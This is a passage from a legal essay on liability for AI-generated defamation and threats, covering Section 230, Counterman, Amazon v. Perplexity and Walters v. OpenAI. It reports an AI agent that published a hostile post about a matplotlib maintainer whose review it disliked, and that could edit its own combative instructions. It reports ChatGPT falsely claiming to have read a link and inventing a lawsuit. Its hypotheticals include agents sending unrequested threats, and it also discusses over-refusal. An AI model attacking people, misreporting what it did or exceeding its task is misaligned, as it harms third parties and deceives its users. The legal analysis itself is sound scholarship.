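- A principal can be careless in training or supervising the agent. For AI, the closest comparison is a defectively designed product, where courts weigh a design's risks against its usefulness.
- A company that hosts a program for others to use must make it reasonably safe if a reasonable person would know that it may cause harm.

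Two techniques then replace the search for a mental state. Where necessary, courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. And where the law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a person, courts would require reasonable care from those who design, maintain and implement the program. Where people already face a stricter rule, such as strict liability or a trustee's high duty, the same rule would apply to AI. The principle is that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by substituting a program for a person.

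Negligence law already uses an objective standard, and contract law already judges people's intentions by how they appear. Ayres and Balkin think subjective standards exist mainly to protect human liberty. In their view, a program has no liberty to lose, so the worry about a chilling effect does not apply to it.

Under this approach, the jury in a libel case would examine the product, including how its designers chose the training material, tested for defamatory output, built filters and responded to new problems. The jury should not compare the model with a careless journalist, because a journalist is supposed to research a story before publishing it and a language model does not work that way. Designers would also have to warn users of heightened risks, though a warning would not excuse a bad design. They would be responsible for foreseeable misuse as well. When several companies build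 and sell the system, each one's duty would depend on its role.

Most of the ordinary rules would still apply to users because users do have intentions. Someone who designs a prompt to produce defamatory material about a public figure, whether or not it is true, would have actual malice. Other users would have to take reasonable steps to check what they pass on. In 2024, Ayres and Balkin thought it was not reasonable to rely on models, but they allowed that it might become reasonable if models one day hallucinate rarely enough.

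The proposal works best for private plaintiffs, for whom negligence is already the usual rule. For public figures it conflicts with *Sullivan*, unless a court holds that the constitutional rule does not cover model output. The argument about chilling is also incomplete, because the threat of a lawsuit can intimidate the company that sells the program.

Ayres and Balkin anticipate an appeal to listeners' rights and reply that constitutional protection is generally the same whether it rests on the rights of speakers or listeners. They add that a listener's interest does not protect a speaker who defames someone with actual malice. But if the protection is the same, readers of chatbot output would seem to be entitled to the actual-malice rule too. The defamation example shows only that the protection has a limit, which *Sullivan* already sets.

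The proposal is even harder to apply to threats. The essay discusses *Counterman* but develops its proposal for defamation and copyright. Applying it to threat prosecutions would replace recklessness with reasonable care, so a developer could be convicted for an oversight. A legislature might accept that standard more readily for a civil claim by the frightened recipient than for a criminal prosecution.

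### Inferring intent from behaviour

Juries infer a person's intent from conduct, so perhaps they could do something similar with machines. Mukherjee and Chang propose "operational agency", a legal fiction for organising evidence after harm occurs. A court would examine observable features of the system, treating its pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictive processing as a proxy for foresight, and its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. The court would then draw a causal graph of the people, companies and programs involved, and use it to divide responsibility among developers, those who adapted the model, deployers and users.

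Mukherjee and Chang are concerned with chains of delegation. In one of their examples, a user asks a program for a report on market trends. The program creates further programs to collect data, and these copy large amounts of protected material. The user's instruction was lawful and general, nobody ordered the copying, and the programs that did it cannot be defendants. Mukherjee and Chang warn that without a method for tracing responsibility, blame may fall on the nearest person, regardless of what that person controlled. They cite the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber self-driving test car, after which prosecutors declined to charge the company.

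Like Ayres and Balkin, Mukherjee and Chang do not want to make AI a legal person. Ayres and Balkin would have the jury look directly at the conduct of the people, while Mukherjee and Chang would have it study the system's behaviour first and work back to the human choices that shaped it.

This method adds little for the sentence about Keller, because the chatbot was answering a question and showed no plan concerning him. Whether the company had a safeguard against invented convictions is useful evidence, but a jury would hear it in an ordinary negligence case. The method is more useful when a program takes a series of steps against someone, because those steps may reveal what its instructions led it to pursue.

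A proxy for intent does not satisfy *Counterman* or *Sullivan*, which require proof of the defendant's actual state of mind. A jury that infers from Neil's emails that he knew he was frightening Amin has reached a conclusion about the defendant. If it infers from a program's behaviour that the program had a goal, it still has to decide what the operator or the developer knew.

### Section 230 and text that a model composes

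A plaintiff who has identified a careless company may also have to overcome Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute that protects websites that carry other people's words. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*, the protection applies only if the defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service, the claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the information, and the information comes from "another information content provider." The statute does not bar federal criminal prosecutions, so it matters much more for libel than for threats.

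*Page* illustrates the usual case. Unpaid contributors wrote seven of the HuffPost articles and could post them without editorial supervision. The trial court held that Section 230 protected the company from liability for those seven, and the Delaware Supreme Court did not need to decide the point.

When a chatbot invents a conviction for Keller, there is no such contributor. The statute counts anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing information as a provider of it, and the company's own system composed the sentence. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law as a congressman, agrees that it does not cover AI output, according to Reason. Justice Gorsuch suggested the same in 2023, though in a remark at oral argument and not in a ruling. He said that AI generates poetry and polemics, which goes beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content" (quoted in GZERO Media's *Section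 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*). Companies may also doubt that Section 230 protects them, since Character.AI had not raised it in the litigation over its chatbots when Fortune (2025) reported on the issue.

Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that the contrary argument, that a model only remixes what other people wrote, should fail when the plaintiff can prove that the false information did not exist anywhere before the chatbot produced it. It also borrows Volokh's point that people, too, speak by rearranging words and patterns they have met, and nobody thinks this excuses their libels. The remix argument is more persuasive when a chatbot accurately quotes a defamatory blog post, because another person made the accusation. A summary that adds a detail missing from its source falls somewhere between invention and accurate quotation.

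Recent rulings about advertising support the same conclusion. In March 2026, in *Bouck*, a federal court in California rejected Meta's Section 230 defence in a suit over scam advertisements that Meta's generative tools had allegedly helped to write. The court reasoned that if the algorithm alone selected text or images, with only "inspiration from the scammers", the plaintiffs could plausibly call the result Meta's own creation. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, writing for the law firm Katten, call that conclusion unprecedented. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the court dismissed the case in June because federal securities law displaced it. In *Suddeth*, also decided in March, the court accepted Meta's Section 230 defence because the plaintiffs complained about how its algorithms amplified content.

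Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) says courts are increasingly reluctant to apply the statute to generative AI, at least when a company asks for dismissal at the start of a case. *Bouck*, which involved such a request and concerned advertisements, supports Keller's argument but does not settle whether a company has immunity for an accusation its chatbot invented.

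### An agent attacks a software maintainer

A person reads a chatbot's answers in a chat window, but an AI agent can also carry out tasks over hours or days, including publishing text, with little supervision. In February 2026, an agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts.

An account named crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement to the library. When Shambaugh closed the proposal, the agent replied with a link to a blog post criticising him (Willison, 2026). The post accused him of "gatekeeping" and said he had rejected the code because an AI agent wrote it, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. Much of this is opinion, which cannot be defamatory unless it implies a false fact. Shambaugh says the agent's posts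 also contained factual hallucinations, which would be the natural basis for a defamation claim.

The operator, who remains anonymous, came forward later that month and called the project a social experiment. Shambaugh reproduces the operator's account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on his blog, The Shamblog. The agent, called MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, a program for operating AI agents. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about its work. When it reported comments from other people, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. After the agent reported negative feedback, the operator told it only to act more professionally, and kept it running for six days after the post.

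A file of standing instructions described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the line "Don't stand down". It also included rules against being offensive or leaking private information, and nothing in it resembled a trick for defeating a model's safety training. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the combative lines were added.

Nobody has verified the operator's story, so Shambaugh gives odds for three explanations. The odds are one careful victim's estimates, but the operator's legal position depends heavily on which explanation is true.

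| How the post came about | Shambaugh's odds | The operator's state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published it without instruction or approval | 75% | No knowledge of the words beforehand; perhaps negligence in the set-up and supervision |
| The operator ordered it, or saw it coming and approved | 20% | Intention to publish an attack; actual malice if the operator knew or seriously doubted that its factual claims were true |
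| A person wrote it or prompted it in a chat, posing as an agent | 5% | The same questions as for any human author |

On the most likely explanation, actual malice seems impossible to prove for the original publication, because the operator could not have doubted claims they had not read. Negligence is much easier to argue, since the operator had given an agent a combative character, a public blog and orders not to ask before replying. It would be easier still if the operator, rather than the agent, had written the worst lines in the file. But negligence would not be enough if Shambaugh counted as a public figure in the dispute. The six days after publication are a separate matter, because by then the operator had at least heard about the reaction and could have read the post.

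The companies that made the underlying models were less directly involved. The operator switched between models from several providers, and no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Their employees might know that an agent could write an abusive post, but it would be hard to prove that any of them held a belief about Shambaugh. The agent's own conduct was directed at him. It researched him, wrote about him and linked to the post in the discussion where he had rejected its code. Mukherjee and Chang's method would give some weight to that sequence, but would trace it back to the operator's instructions and the lack of any check before publication.

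### Who acts when an agent acts?

A federal appeals court considered a related question in Amazon's suit against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser has an optional assistant that can look for products on Amazon at a user's request. Amazon had told the company that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome, and sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, lifted an order that had kept the assistant off Amazon's site. It was the first federal appeals court to address AI agents under that statute, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

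The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The Ninth Circuit wrote that Perplexity's assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", as quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers either. The assistant sent screenshots to Perplexity's servers and received directions for navigating the site, but only the user's browser communicated with Amazon, so it was the user who accessed the site. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the statute could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the ruling stayed in place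 in September.

The court left chatbot companies little room to use the decision to argue that their users are the speakers. It expressly declined to say whether Perplexity could escape liability for its assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims, and libel is a tort. It also left open whether a developer with more control over its agent could be the one who gains access, as ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes.

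The reasoning may even help Keller. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the outcome depended on how the product was built, since Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. In an ordinary chatbot, the company's servers send the sentence about Keller directly to the neighbour. For MJ Rathbun, the comparison suggests looking to the operator, who ran the agent on a virtual machine and gave it its accounts. But the court was deciding who entered a computer, and a person can do that through an agent without knowing what the agent will write there.

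In California civil suits, defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Assembly Bill 316 established this rule in *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 1, 2026. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A University of San Diego (2025) letter urging the governor to sign the bill said that it only clarified what even its opponents agreed the law should be.

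If California law governed a suit by Shambaugh, the operator could not defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own. It could still argue that nobody would have foreseen the attack, or that a model provider was partly to blame. A developer sued by a public figure could also still argue that none of its employees knew the statement was false, because the First Amendment requires the public figure to prove the defendant's state of mind, and a state legislature cannot remove that requirement. The statute covers only civil actions, so it would not help a prosecutor who had to show that someone was reckless about a threat.

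## When is a machine-written threat a true threat?

To charge someone over a model's message, a prosecutor would first have to show that the message was a true threat. The U.S. Supreme Court developed the test in cases about a draft protester, cross burners, a man who posted violent lyrics and a man who repeatedly messaged a singer. In each case a person had chosen the words or the symbol, and the justices argued about what else they had to intend or know.

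### A rifle, a burning cross and a mortar

In August 1966 an 18-year-old named Watts joined a discussion of police brutality at a rally near the Washington Monument. He told the group that he had to report for an army physical and would not go. He said that if anyone made him carry a rifle, "the first man I want to get in my sights is ..." A jury convicted him of threatening President Lyndon Johnson. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Watts v. United States* (1969), calling the remark "political hyperbole". The Court relied on the setting, the listeners' laughter, and the fact that the remark depended on a condition Watts had vowed would never come about.

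Justice William O. Douglas, concurring, gave an example of how badly courts can go wrong without context. A fifteenth-century innkeeper reportedly told his son that he would make him "heir to the Crown". The Crown was the name of the inn, but the authorities hanged, drew and quartered the father for imagining the king's death.

Prosecutors still bring threat cases over statements that may be hyperbole. In 2026 the Justice Department charged James Comey, a former FBI director, over an Instagram photograph of seashells arranged to read "8647". Donald Trump is the 47th president, and "86" is restaurant slang for getting rid of something. Techdirt's *true threats*, a collection of posts on a blog fiercely opposed to the prosecution, reported in August that the government was relying partly on AI prompts to support its case. Although a model can list the possible meanings of a slang term, a jury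 has to decide what this photograph conveyed to the people who saw it.

In *Virginia v. Black*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that Virginia could ban burning a cross with intent to intimidate. But the state's law also let jurors treat the burning itself as evidence of that intent. Four justices found this provision unconstitutional because it let jurors ignore the difference between a cross burned on a neighbour's lawn, which may be a threat, and one burned at a rally of like-minded people, which may express an ideology.

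The same objection could apply to Ayres and Balkin's proposal that courts presume a program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions. If a prosecutor used that presumption against the person behind the program, the defence could argue that jurors were again inferring a guilty mind from the act alone.

The next defendant, Anthony Elonis, began posting violent lyrics on Facebook under the name "Tone Dougie" after his wife left him in 2010. He wrote about killing her, shooting children in a kindergarten and slitting an FBI agent's throat. In one post, he named a good spot for firing a mortar at his wife's house and included a diagram. Elonis often added disclaimers that the lyrics were "fictitious". His wife feared for her life and obtained a protection order.

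In *Elonis v. United States* (2015, reproduced on FindLaw), the Supreme Court rejected a jury instruction that allowed conviction if a reasonable person would have foreseen that readers would take the defendant's posts as serious threats. The Court found that the instruction wrongly required only negligence. It was interpreting a federal statute, and it left open both the constitutional question and whether recklessness would be enough. It also explained that a person who receives an anonymous letter reading "I'm going to kill you" has received a threat, even if the author wrongly expected the recipient to take it as a joke.

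An anonymous letter is a useful comparison for machine output because its recipient can judge only the words and the circumstances. A company may label its chatbot's text as fiction or as machine-generated, but the text could still frighten its recipient. Elonis's wife was frightened despite his disclaimers, and the details about her home were accurate.

### Hundreds of messages to a singer

Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a local singer between 2014 and 2016. They had never met, she never replied, and each time she blocked him he opened a new account. Some messages were banal, such as "Good morning sweetheart". Others suggested that he was watching her, and several were hostile, including "Staying in cyber life is going to kill you" and "Die." She slept badly, stopped walking alone and cancelled performances.

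Colorado charged him under a stalking law. It covers repeated communications that cause someone serious emotional distress and would have the same effect on a reasonable person. The messages were the state's only evidence, and Counterman argued that the First Amendment protected them. The trial judge therefore had to decide whether they were true threats, and applied Colorado's reasonable-person rule. Courts in the state consider:

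- the statement's role in a broader exchange;
- the medium and its conventions;
- the manner of delivery, for example whether it was anonymous or public;
- the relationship between speaker and recipient;
- the reaction of the people whom the speaker meant to reach or could have expected to reach.

The state did not have to show that Counterman realised how others would understand his messages. The jury convicted him, and Colorado's appeals court upheld the conviction.

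In June 2023 the U.S. Supreme Court set that judgment aside. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, decided that the risk of chilling lawful speech called for some subjective standard, and she chose recklessness over knowledge or purpose. She reasoned that each stricter standard would block more prosecutions while doing less and less for free expression, and that reckless people are blameworthy because they choose to run the risk. Recklessness was also already the rule for libels of public figures, and Kagan saw no reason to protect threats more than libels. Lawful speech that resembles a threat is, if anything, less important to public debate than truthful criticism of officials.

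Justice Sotomayor agreed that Counterman's conviction could not stand, but she thought the Court had decided too much. In the part of her opinion on stalking, which Justice Gorsuch joined, she noted that Counterman had repeatedly contacted an unwilling person. A law against such conduct raises fewer free speech problems than a law against a single remark, so recklessness was "amply sufficient" there. She would have required intent for threats in general. She worried about a student who sends a classmate violent song lyrics, and about juries that misread the slang of religious and cultural minorities.

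Sotomayor's best example is Charles Evers, a civil rights leader who told a crowd that if boycott breakers went into racist stores, "we're gonna break your damn neck." The Court had held that the speech was not incitement because Evers lacked the required intent. Under the new rule, she argued, a prosecutor could call the same speech a threat and would have to prove only that Evers knew some people might find it threatening.

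Justice Amy Coney Barrett, joined by Justice Thomas, would have kept Colorado's rule. She noted that courts already use objective standards for fighting words, misleading advertising and libels of private people. She thought the definition of a true threat was narrow enough to protect innocent speakers if jurors consider the whole context. She also found it perverse that private people now have less protection against threats than against libel, since they presumably value their lives more than their reputations. She called recklessness a "Goldilocks judgment". Thomas added a short dissent against borrowing anything from *Sullivan*. If the Court overruled *Sullivan*, the recklessness rule for threats would lose its main model.

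### Does the chilling argument apply to a machine?

Kagan's argument is about people who hold back lawful remarks out of fear of the law. A model does not do this, but its developer might, and one of the precedents Kagan cites suggests that this is enough for her argument to apply.

In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Court refused to let a state punish a bookseller for having an obscene book in his shop when he did not know what was in it. The bookseller had not written the book and may have had no message of his own. But a bookseller who could go to prison for the contents of any book in his shop would stock only the books he had read, and his customers would lose many lawful ones. A developer cannot read its model's answers in advance. It could reduce its risk by training the model to refuse whole subjects, but this would cause over-refusal, where the model declines lawful and harmless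 requests. A novelist might then get no help with a ransom note, and a woman preparing for court might be unable to get a summary of her former husband's threats because the summary would have to repeat them.

One reply is that the novelist can still write the ransom note herself, whereas nobody else can make a silenced speaker's remark for him. Another is that developers earn money by answering questions, so they have a reason not to refuse too much. The Court also noted in *Counterman* that commercial speech is less vulnerable to chilling than most other speech. This last point is weaker than it looks, because commercial speech means roughly advertising, and a newspaper that sells copies still has the full protection of *Sullivan*.

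A better reply is that the rule would do more than let some guilty people escape for lack of proof, which Kagan accepted. When a model produces a threat without anyone's knowledge, there is no mental state to prove, so the rule would block every such prosecution, not just the difficult ones. Threats themselves also chill speech. Sotomayor noted that they can frighten people into silence, and Counterman's victim gave up part of her career.

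The chilling argument therefore seems sound against punishing developers for every threatening sentence their models produce. It is much less convincing as a defence of a company whose staff know that its chatbot keeps threatening a particular woman and leave it running. A recklessness rule distinguishes these cases reasonably well, provided that a court can find that somebody had the relevant knowledge.

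### Who could face conviction?

People have less control over the words in each successive situation of the four in the table, except when a chatbot threatens its own user. In that case, the doubt is mostly about what the words mean.

| Situation | Would a reasonable recipient see a true threat? | Who could be guilty if recklessness is enough? | Who could be guilty if the law required purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
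| A user has a model draft a threat and sends it | Yes | The user | The user, if he wanted to frighten the recipient |
| A chatbot threatens its own user | Usually not | Ordinarily nobody | Nobody, unless staff designed it to frighten people |
| A public chatbot describes violence against a named person at someone's request | Sometimes, depending on the detail and the request | Perhaps the person who asked | The person who asked, if he wanted the target to be afraid |
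| An agent sends a threat that nobody asked for | Often | Nobody, at least for the first message | Nobody |

A pure reasonable-person standard would change less than one might expect. Barrett would not have required a defendant to realise that his message was threatening, but even she would have acquitted the courier who delivered a sealed envelope without knowing its contents. For most machine-written threats, conviction depends more on proving that somebody knew the contents than on whether the standard is recklessness or negligence.

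#### A person sends what a model drafted

When Neil asks a chatbot for a menacing email and sends it to Ruth Amin, the use of a model hardly matters, because Amin still receives a threat from a man she knows. Neil reads the draft, understands it and sends it, so he is at least reckless, and his request probably proves purpose as well. The developer's staff know nothing about Neil or Amin, so they would not normally be liable even as accomplices, because accomplice liability usually requires an intention to help with the crime.

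Neil's position changes if he did not know what he was sending. The Court mentions the old example of a foreigner who conveys a threat in English without understanding the language, and calls it "fairly preposterous". The same thing could easily happen with a chatbot if Neil asked for a stern reminder in Polish, which he cannot read, and received a threat. If he honestly believed he was sending a reminder, he would have the foreigner's defence. A prosecutor would look in the chat log for signs that he had guessed what the message said and avoided finding out, which courts sometimes treat as knowledge.

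Two Florida cases from 2026 connect chatbots with threats, but in both the accused wrote the words. In one, Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst, told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI. He had also been harassing her directly by phone, text and social media. The sheriff's office received only his side of the ChatGPT conversation, and a deputy who read it saw repeated rehearsal and planning, not vague venting. Prosecutors charged him with aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and unlawful use of a phone, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026) reports that he pleaded guilty in August. Under the plea agreement, he received eight years' probation, with no prison term and no felony conviction on his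 record.

Because of the plea, no jury had to decide whether Zhou was reckless. His messages would have made recklessness easier to prove. Barrett complained that under the majority's rule a lucky defendant may leave no evidence of his state of mind, but people who discuss their plans with a chatbot, or ask a model to make an email more frightening, leave a great deal of it.

In the other, harder case, police arrested a 30-year-old woman from Bonita Springs in September after she allegedly told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that she was going to shoot up the sheriff's office. Dellinger (2026) reports in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included 'Threats'* that an automated monitoring system flagged the messages and human reviewers alerted the police. She faces up to 15 years in prison for making written threats. The sheriff says she told officers that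 she used Claude like a "diary".

Sotomayor noted, with *Watts* in mind, that a true threat need not reach its target, so the user's never having written to the sheriff is not a complete defence. But Watts spoke to other people. If the user believed that only a program would see her messages, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that she consciously disregarded a risk that someone would take them as a threat. The case against her is stronger if she knew that employees might review them.

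#### A chatbot threatens its own user

Suppose Amin asks a chatbot for help with a spreadsheet and it replies, "I know where you live and I am coming tonight." The reply would be alarming, but a true threat has to convey a real possibility that violence will follow. Amin knows she is using a program that cannot come to her house. The medium and its conventions, which are on Colorado's list of factors, would count heavily against finding a threat. A reply such as "You should be dead" is even further from a true threat, because it expresses a hostile wish without saying that anybody will act on it.

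There are exceptions. The chatbot may be posing as a human being, or it may control the locks and heating in Amin's home. The user may be a child, in which case the reaction of a foreseeable recipient should carry some weight. And if the chatbot gives Amin's real address, she may suspect that an employee or a hacker is behind the message.

Even when the words qualify as a true threat, it is hard to identify a guilty person. Nobody at the company knew what this reply contained. The question is harder when a company's staff know from experience that such replies occur. Suppose a chatbot gives a billion replies a day and one in ten million contains a convincing threat. The staff can be almost certain that it will produce about a hundred threats that day, though any particular reply is almost certainly harmless.

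Whether that counts as recklessness is unsettled, because the *Counterman* majority required a "substantial" and unjustifiable risk without saying how large the risk must be. A prosecutor could say that a hundred frightened people a day is substantial, and the company would answer that the useful replies justify the risk. Sotomayor suggested that future courts borrow the stricter version of recklessness from libel law, which would require a high degree of awareness that the statement was *probably* threatening. No employee could have that awareness about a one-in-ten-million event. Her suggestion is not binding, but it would matter more to developers than to people like Counterman, who know each message they send.

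The answer would be simpler if staff had designed the chatbot to scare people into paying a debt. They would then be using it to make threats, and leaving the exact wording to the model should not excuse them. A horror game is different because its players have asked to be scared and know that nobody means to hurt them.

#### A public chatbot describes violence on request

Suppose a social network runs a chatbot that replies publicly whenever someone tags it. A stranger asks it for a scene in which he breaks into Martin Keller's house and beats him. The chatbot posts one that includes Keller's real street, the type of lock on his back door and the time he goes to bed.

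Writers can describe violence without threatening it, as crime novels do, and *Watts* protects even crude fantasies about a president. But Elonis's posts also looked like entertainment, and the accurate details about his wife's house made them frightening. Keller may reasonably conclude that the stranger is thinking of doing what he asked the chatbot to describe. The request is part of the context, so the two posts together may convey a threat that neither would convey alone, and the stranger is the one who seems to intend the violence.

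The stranger is then the obvious defendant. He knew roughly what would appear because he had asked for it, and he chose to ask in public and to name Keller. If he realised that Keller or his friends might take the exchange seriously, he was reckless. He could argue that he expected a cartoonish scene and that the chatbot added the lock and the bedtime without being asked. A jury might believe him about those details and still convict him if the request was menacing enough.

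The company's staff probably learn what the post contains only when Keller complains. The majority in *Counterman* described a reckless speaker as someone who knows the risk and "delivers" the statement anyway, but here the delivery came before the staff knew about the post. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that leaving the post online counts as continuing to deliver it. Incitement, which requires intent, would be no easier to prove. The company is more exposed to liability if employees do nothing after learning that the chatbot writes such scenes about Keller whenever anyone asks, since they would then know about the risk before the next post appeared.

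#### An agent sends a threat that nobody requested

Suppose Neil gives an AI agent access to his email and tells it to recover money that Amin owes him. After two polite reminders, the agent writes, "I will hurt you." Neil is asleep when it sends the message. Amin sees Neil's name on it and has no reason to suspect that software wrote it.

This can be a true threat under the majority's meaning test, because Amin would reasonably conclude that Neil means to injure her. Sotomayor would presumably disagree, since nobody intended the message as a threat. Neil is not guilty on either view. Like the courier with the sealed envelope, he does not know the message's contents, although this message carries his own name. The developer's staff know even less about it.

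Unlike the Court's courier, however, Neil might not be entirely innocent. He might have read reports of agents threatening debtors, or told the agent to do whatever it takes. Read literally, the envelope example still protects him, because he only suspected that a threat might follow and did not know what the message contained. But the Court was explaining a point nobody disputed, and had no reason to consider a courier who suspects what he is carrying. A prosecutor could argue that releasing an agent despite a known risk of threats is itself reckless. The prosecutor would not need that argument if Neil had told the agent to frighten Amin, because he would have ordered a threat and left only the wording to the software.

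No court seems to have ruled on a threat that a model composed entirely on its own. Until one does, the most likely result is that a first message to Amin counts as a true threat but nobody can go to prison for it.

### Lawsuits and protective orders

Whether *Counterman* applies to civil cases matters because Amin may care less about a prosecution than about making the messages stop, and because a developer is more likely to be sued than charged with a crime. Barrett thought it plainly did, because the decision interprets the First Amendment and not a criminal statute. She predicted that victims would no longer be able to get restraining orders without proof that the person who made the threat anticipated causing fear. She expected the same difficulty in civil suits under the federal law that protects abortion clinics and places of worship, and when public schools and employers discipline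 people for threats.

Kagan did not answer this part of Barrett's dissent, though some of her reasoning supports its prediction. She noted that the recklessness rule for libel applies in both civil and criminal cases, and that the intent requirement for incitement also limits civil liability. But she stated the holding in terms of what "the State must prove" and wrote throughout about prosecutions. A dissent does not bind lower courts, so a judge could still decide that a private lawsuit or a restraining order requires less proof than a prosecution.

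If Barrett is right, Keller, as a private person, could recover for a chatbot's false accusation by proving that its developer was careless. Amin, suing over a threat of violence from the same chatbot, would have to prove that somebody was reckless, and for a first message she would probably fail. Her lawyers would try to avoid that requirement by calling the product defective, as the plaintiff did in *Garcia*. The company would respond that her fear came entirely from what the words conveyed, so the constitutional standard for threats should apply whatever she calls the claim.

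If civil courts do not follow *Counterman*, Amin could argue that Neil or the developer failed to take reasonable care, without having to show that anyone had noticed the risk. She would still need a recognised legal claim, and courts are often cautious about compensating fear without physical injury.

A protective order may be easier to obtain than damages because it is meant to prevent future harm. Once Amin tells Neil what the agent wrote, Neil knows it can produce threats. If he leaves it connected to his email and it threatens her again, he can no longer compare himself to an ignorant courier. Even on Barrett's reading, a judge would have evidence that Neil expected Amin to be afraid. The judge could order him to disconnect the agent or block it from writing to her, and if he disobeyed, the violation would be his own.

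Repetition might help Amin in another way. An agent can send hundreds of messages as easily as one, and many might be as bland as "Good morning sweetheart". Sotomayor pointed out that persistent unwanted contact can be stalking whatever the messages contain, which gives legislatures more room to restrict it. A law that required people to stop their agents from contacting someone who has objected would apply whether or not any message was a threat. But *Counterman* was itself a stalking case, and the majority still applied the rule for true threats because Colorado's case rested on the messages alone. Amin would have a stronger case if she complained about the number of messages and Neil's refusal to stop them, rather than their content.

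## Would a reasonable reader believe a chatbot's accusation?

Keller's libel suit, like a threat prosecution, would start with the meaning test. He would lose if no reasonable reader would take the sentence about his fraud conviction as a statement of fact. OpenAI won partly on this ground in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court in Georgia decided on May 19, 2025. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) describes the case as the first to accuse an AI developer of defaming someone through a hallucination.

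### The lawsuit that ChatGPT invented

Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated radio shows about gun rights. Frederick Riehl, a friend of his for more than ten years, edits the gun-rights website AmmoLand.com and in 2023 sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation. On May 3 that year, the foundation sued Washington State's attorney general over his office's investigation of it. Riehl received a press release with a link to the complaint and asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint.

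OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) reconstructs the conversation from the logs. Riehl first pasted in passages from the complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them correctly. He then opened a new chat and pasted only the link. ChatGPT replied that it had no access to the internet, which was true of the version he was using, GPT-3.5 Turbo. When he pasted the link again, ChatGPT apologised, claimed to have reviewed the document, and described a suit accusing the foundation's unnamed treasurer of embezzlement. Riehl asked once more whether it could read the link. It answered yes and identified the defendant as Mark Walters.

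When Riehl asked for the paragraph about Walters, ChatGPT supplied one. According to *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025), ChatGPT also produced the full text of a complaint called *Gottlieb v. Walters*. The complaint alleged that Walters had taken the foundation's money for personal expenses and altered bank statements to hide it. No such case exists, and Walters was never the foundation's treasurer.

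Riehl had the real complaint and knew that Walters had no role in the foundation's finances. He searched the web for the embezzlement story and found nothing, and the case number in ChatGPT's output belonged to an unrelated suit. He then phoned Alan Gottlieb, the head of the foundation and the supposed plaintiff, who told him the story was completely made up. Riehl knew within about ninety minutes that the accusation was false. When he challenged ChatGPT, its replies still described the document as a genuine complaint. He never published the story. The next day he and Walters each entered the same prompts, but neither could reproduce the accusation.

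### Why Walters lost

Walters sued in June 2023. The Superior Court of Gwinnett County's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* let the suit go ahead in January 2024 without giving reasons. After both sides had gathered evidence, Judge Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when no important fact is in genuine dispute. She found against Walters on meaning, fault and damages, any one of which would have been enough to defeat the claim.

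She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have concluded that the output communicated "actual facts" about Walters. Goldman quotes her reasons in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes gave "flat-out fictional responses", and OpenAI had repeatedly warned him about mistakes. ChatGPT had also told him that it could not open the link and that its knowledge ended in September 2021, long before the foundation sued.

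On fault, Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product that it knew would invent things. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, because a developer would have to pay for every error "no matter the care it took". Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters called no one to contradict him.

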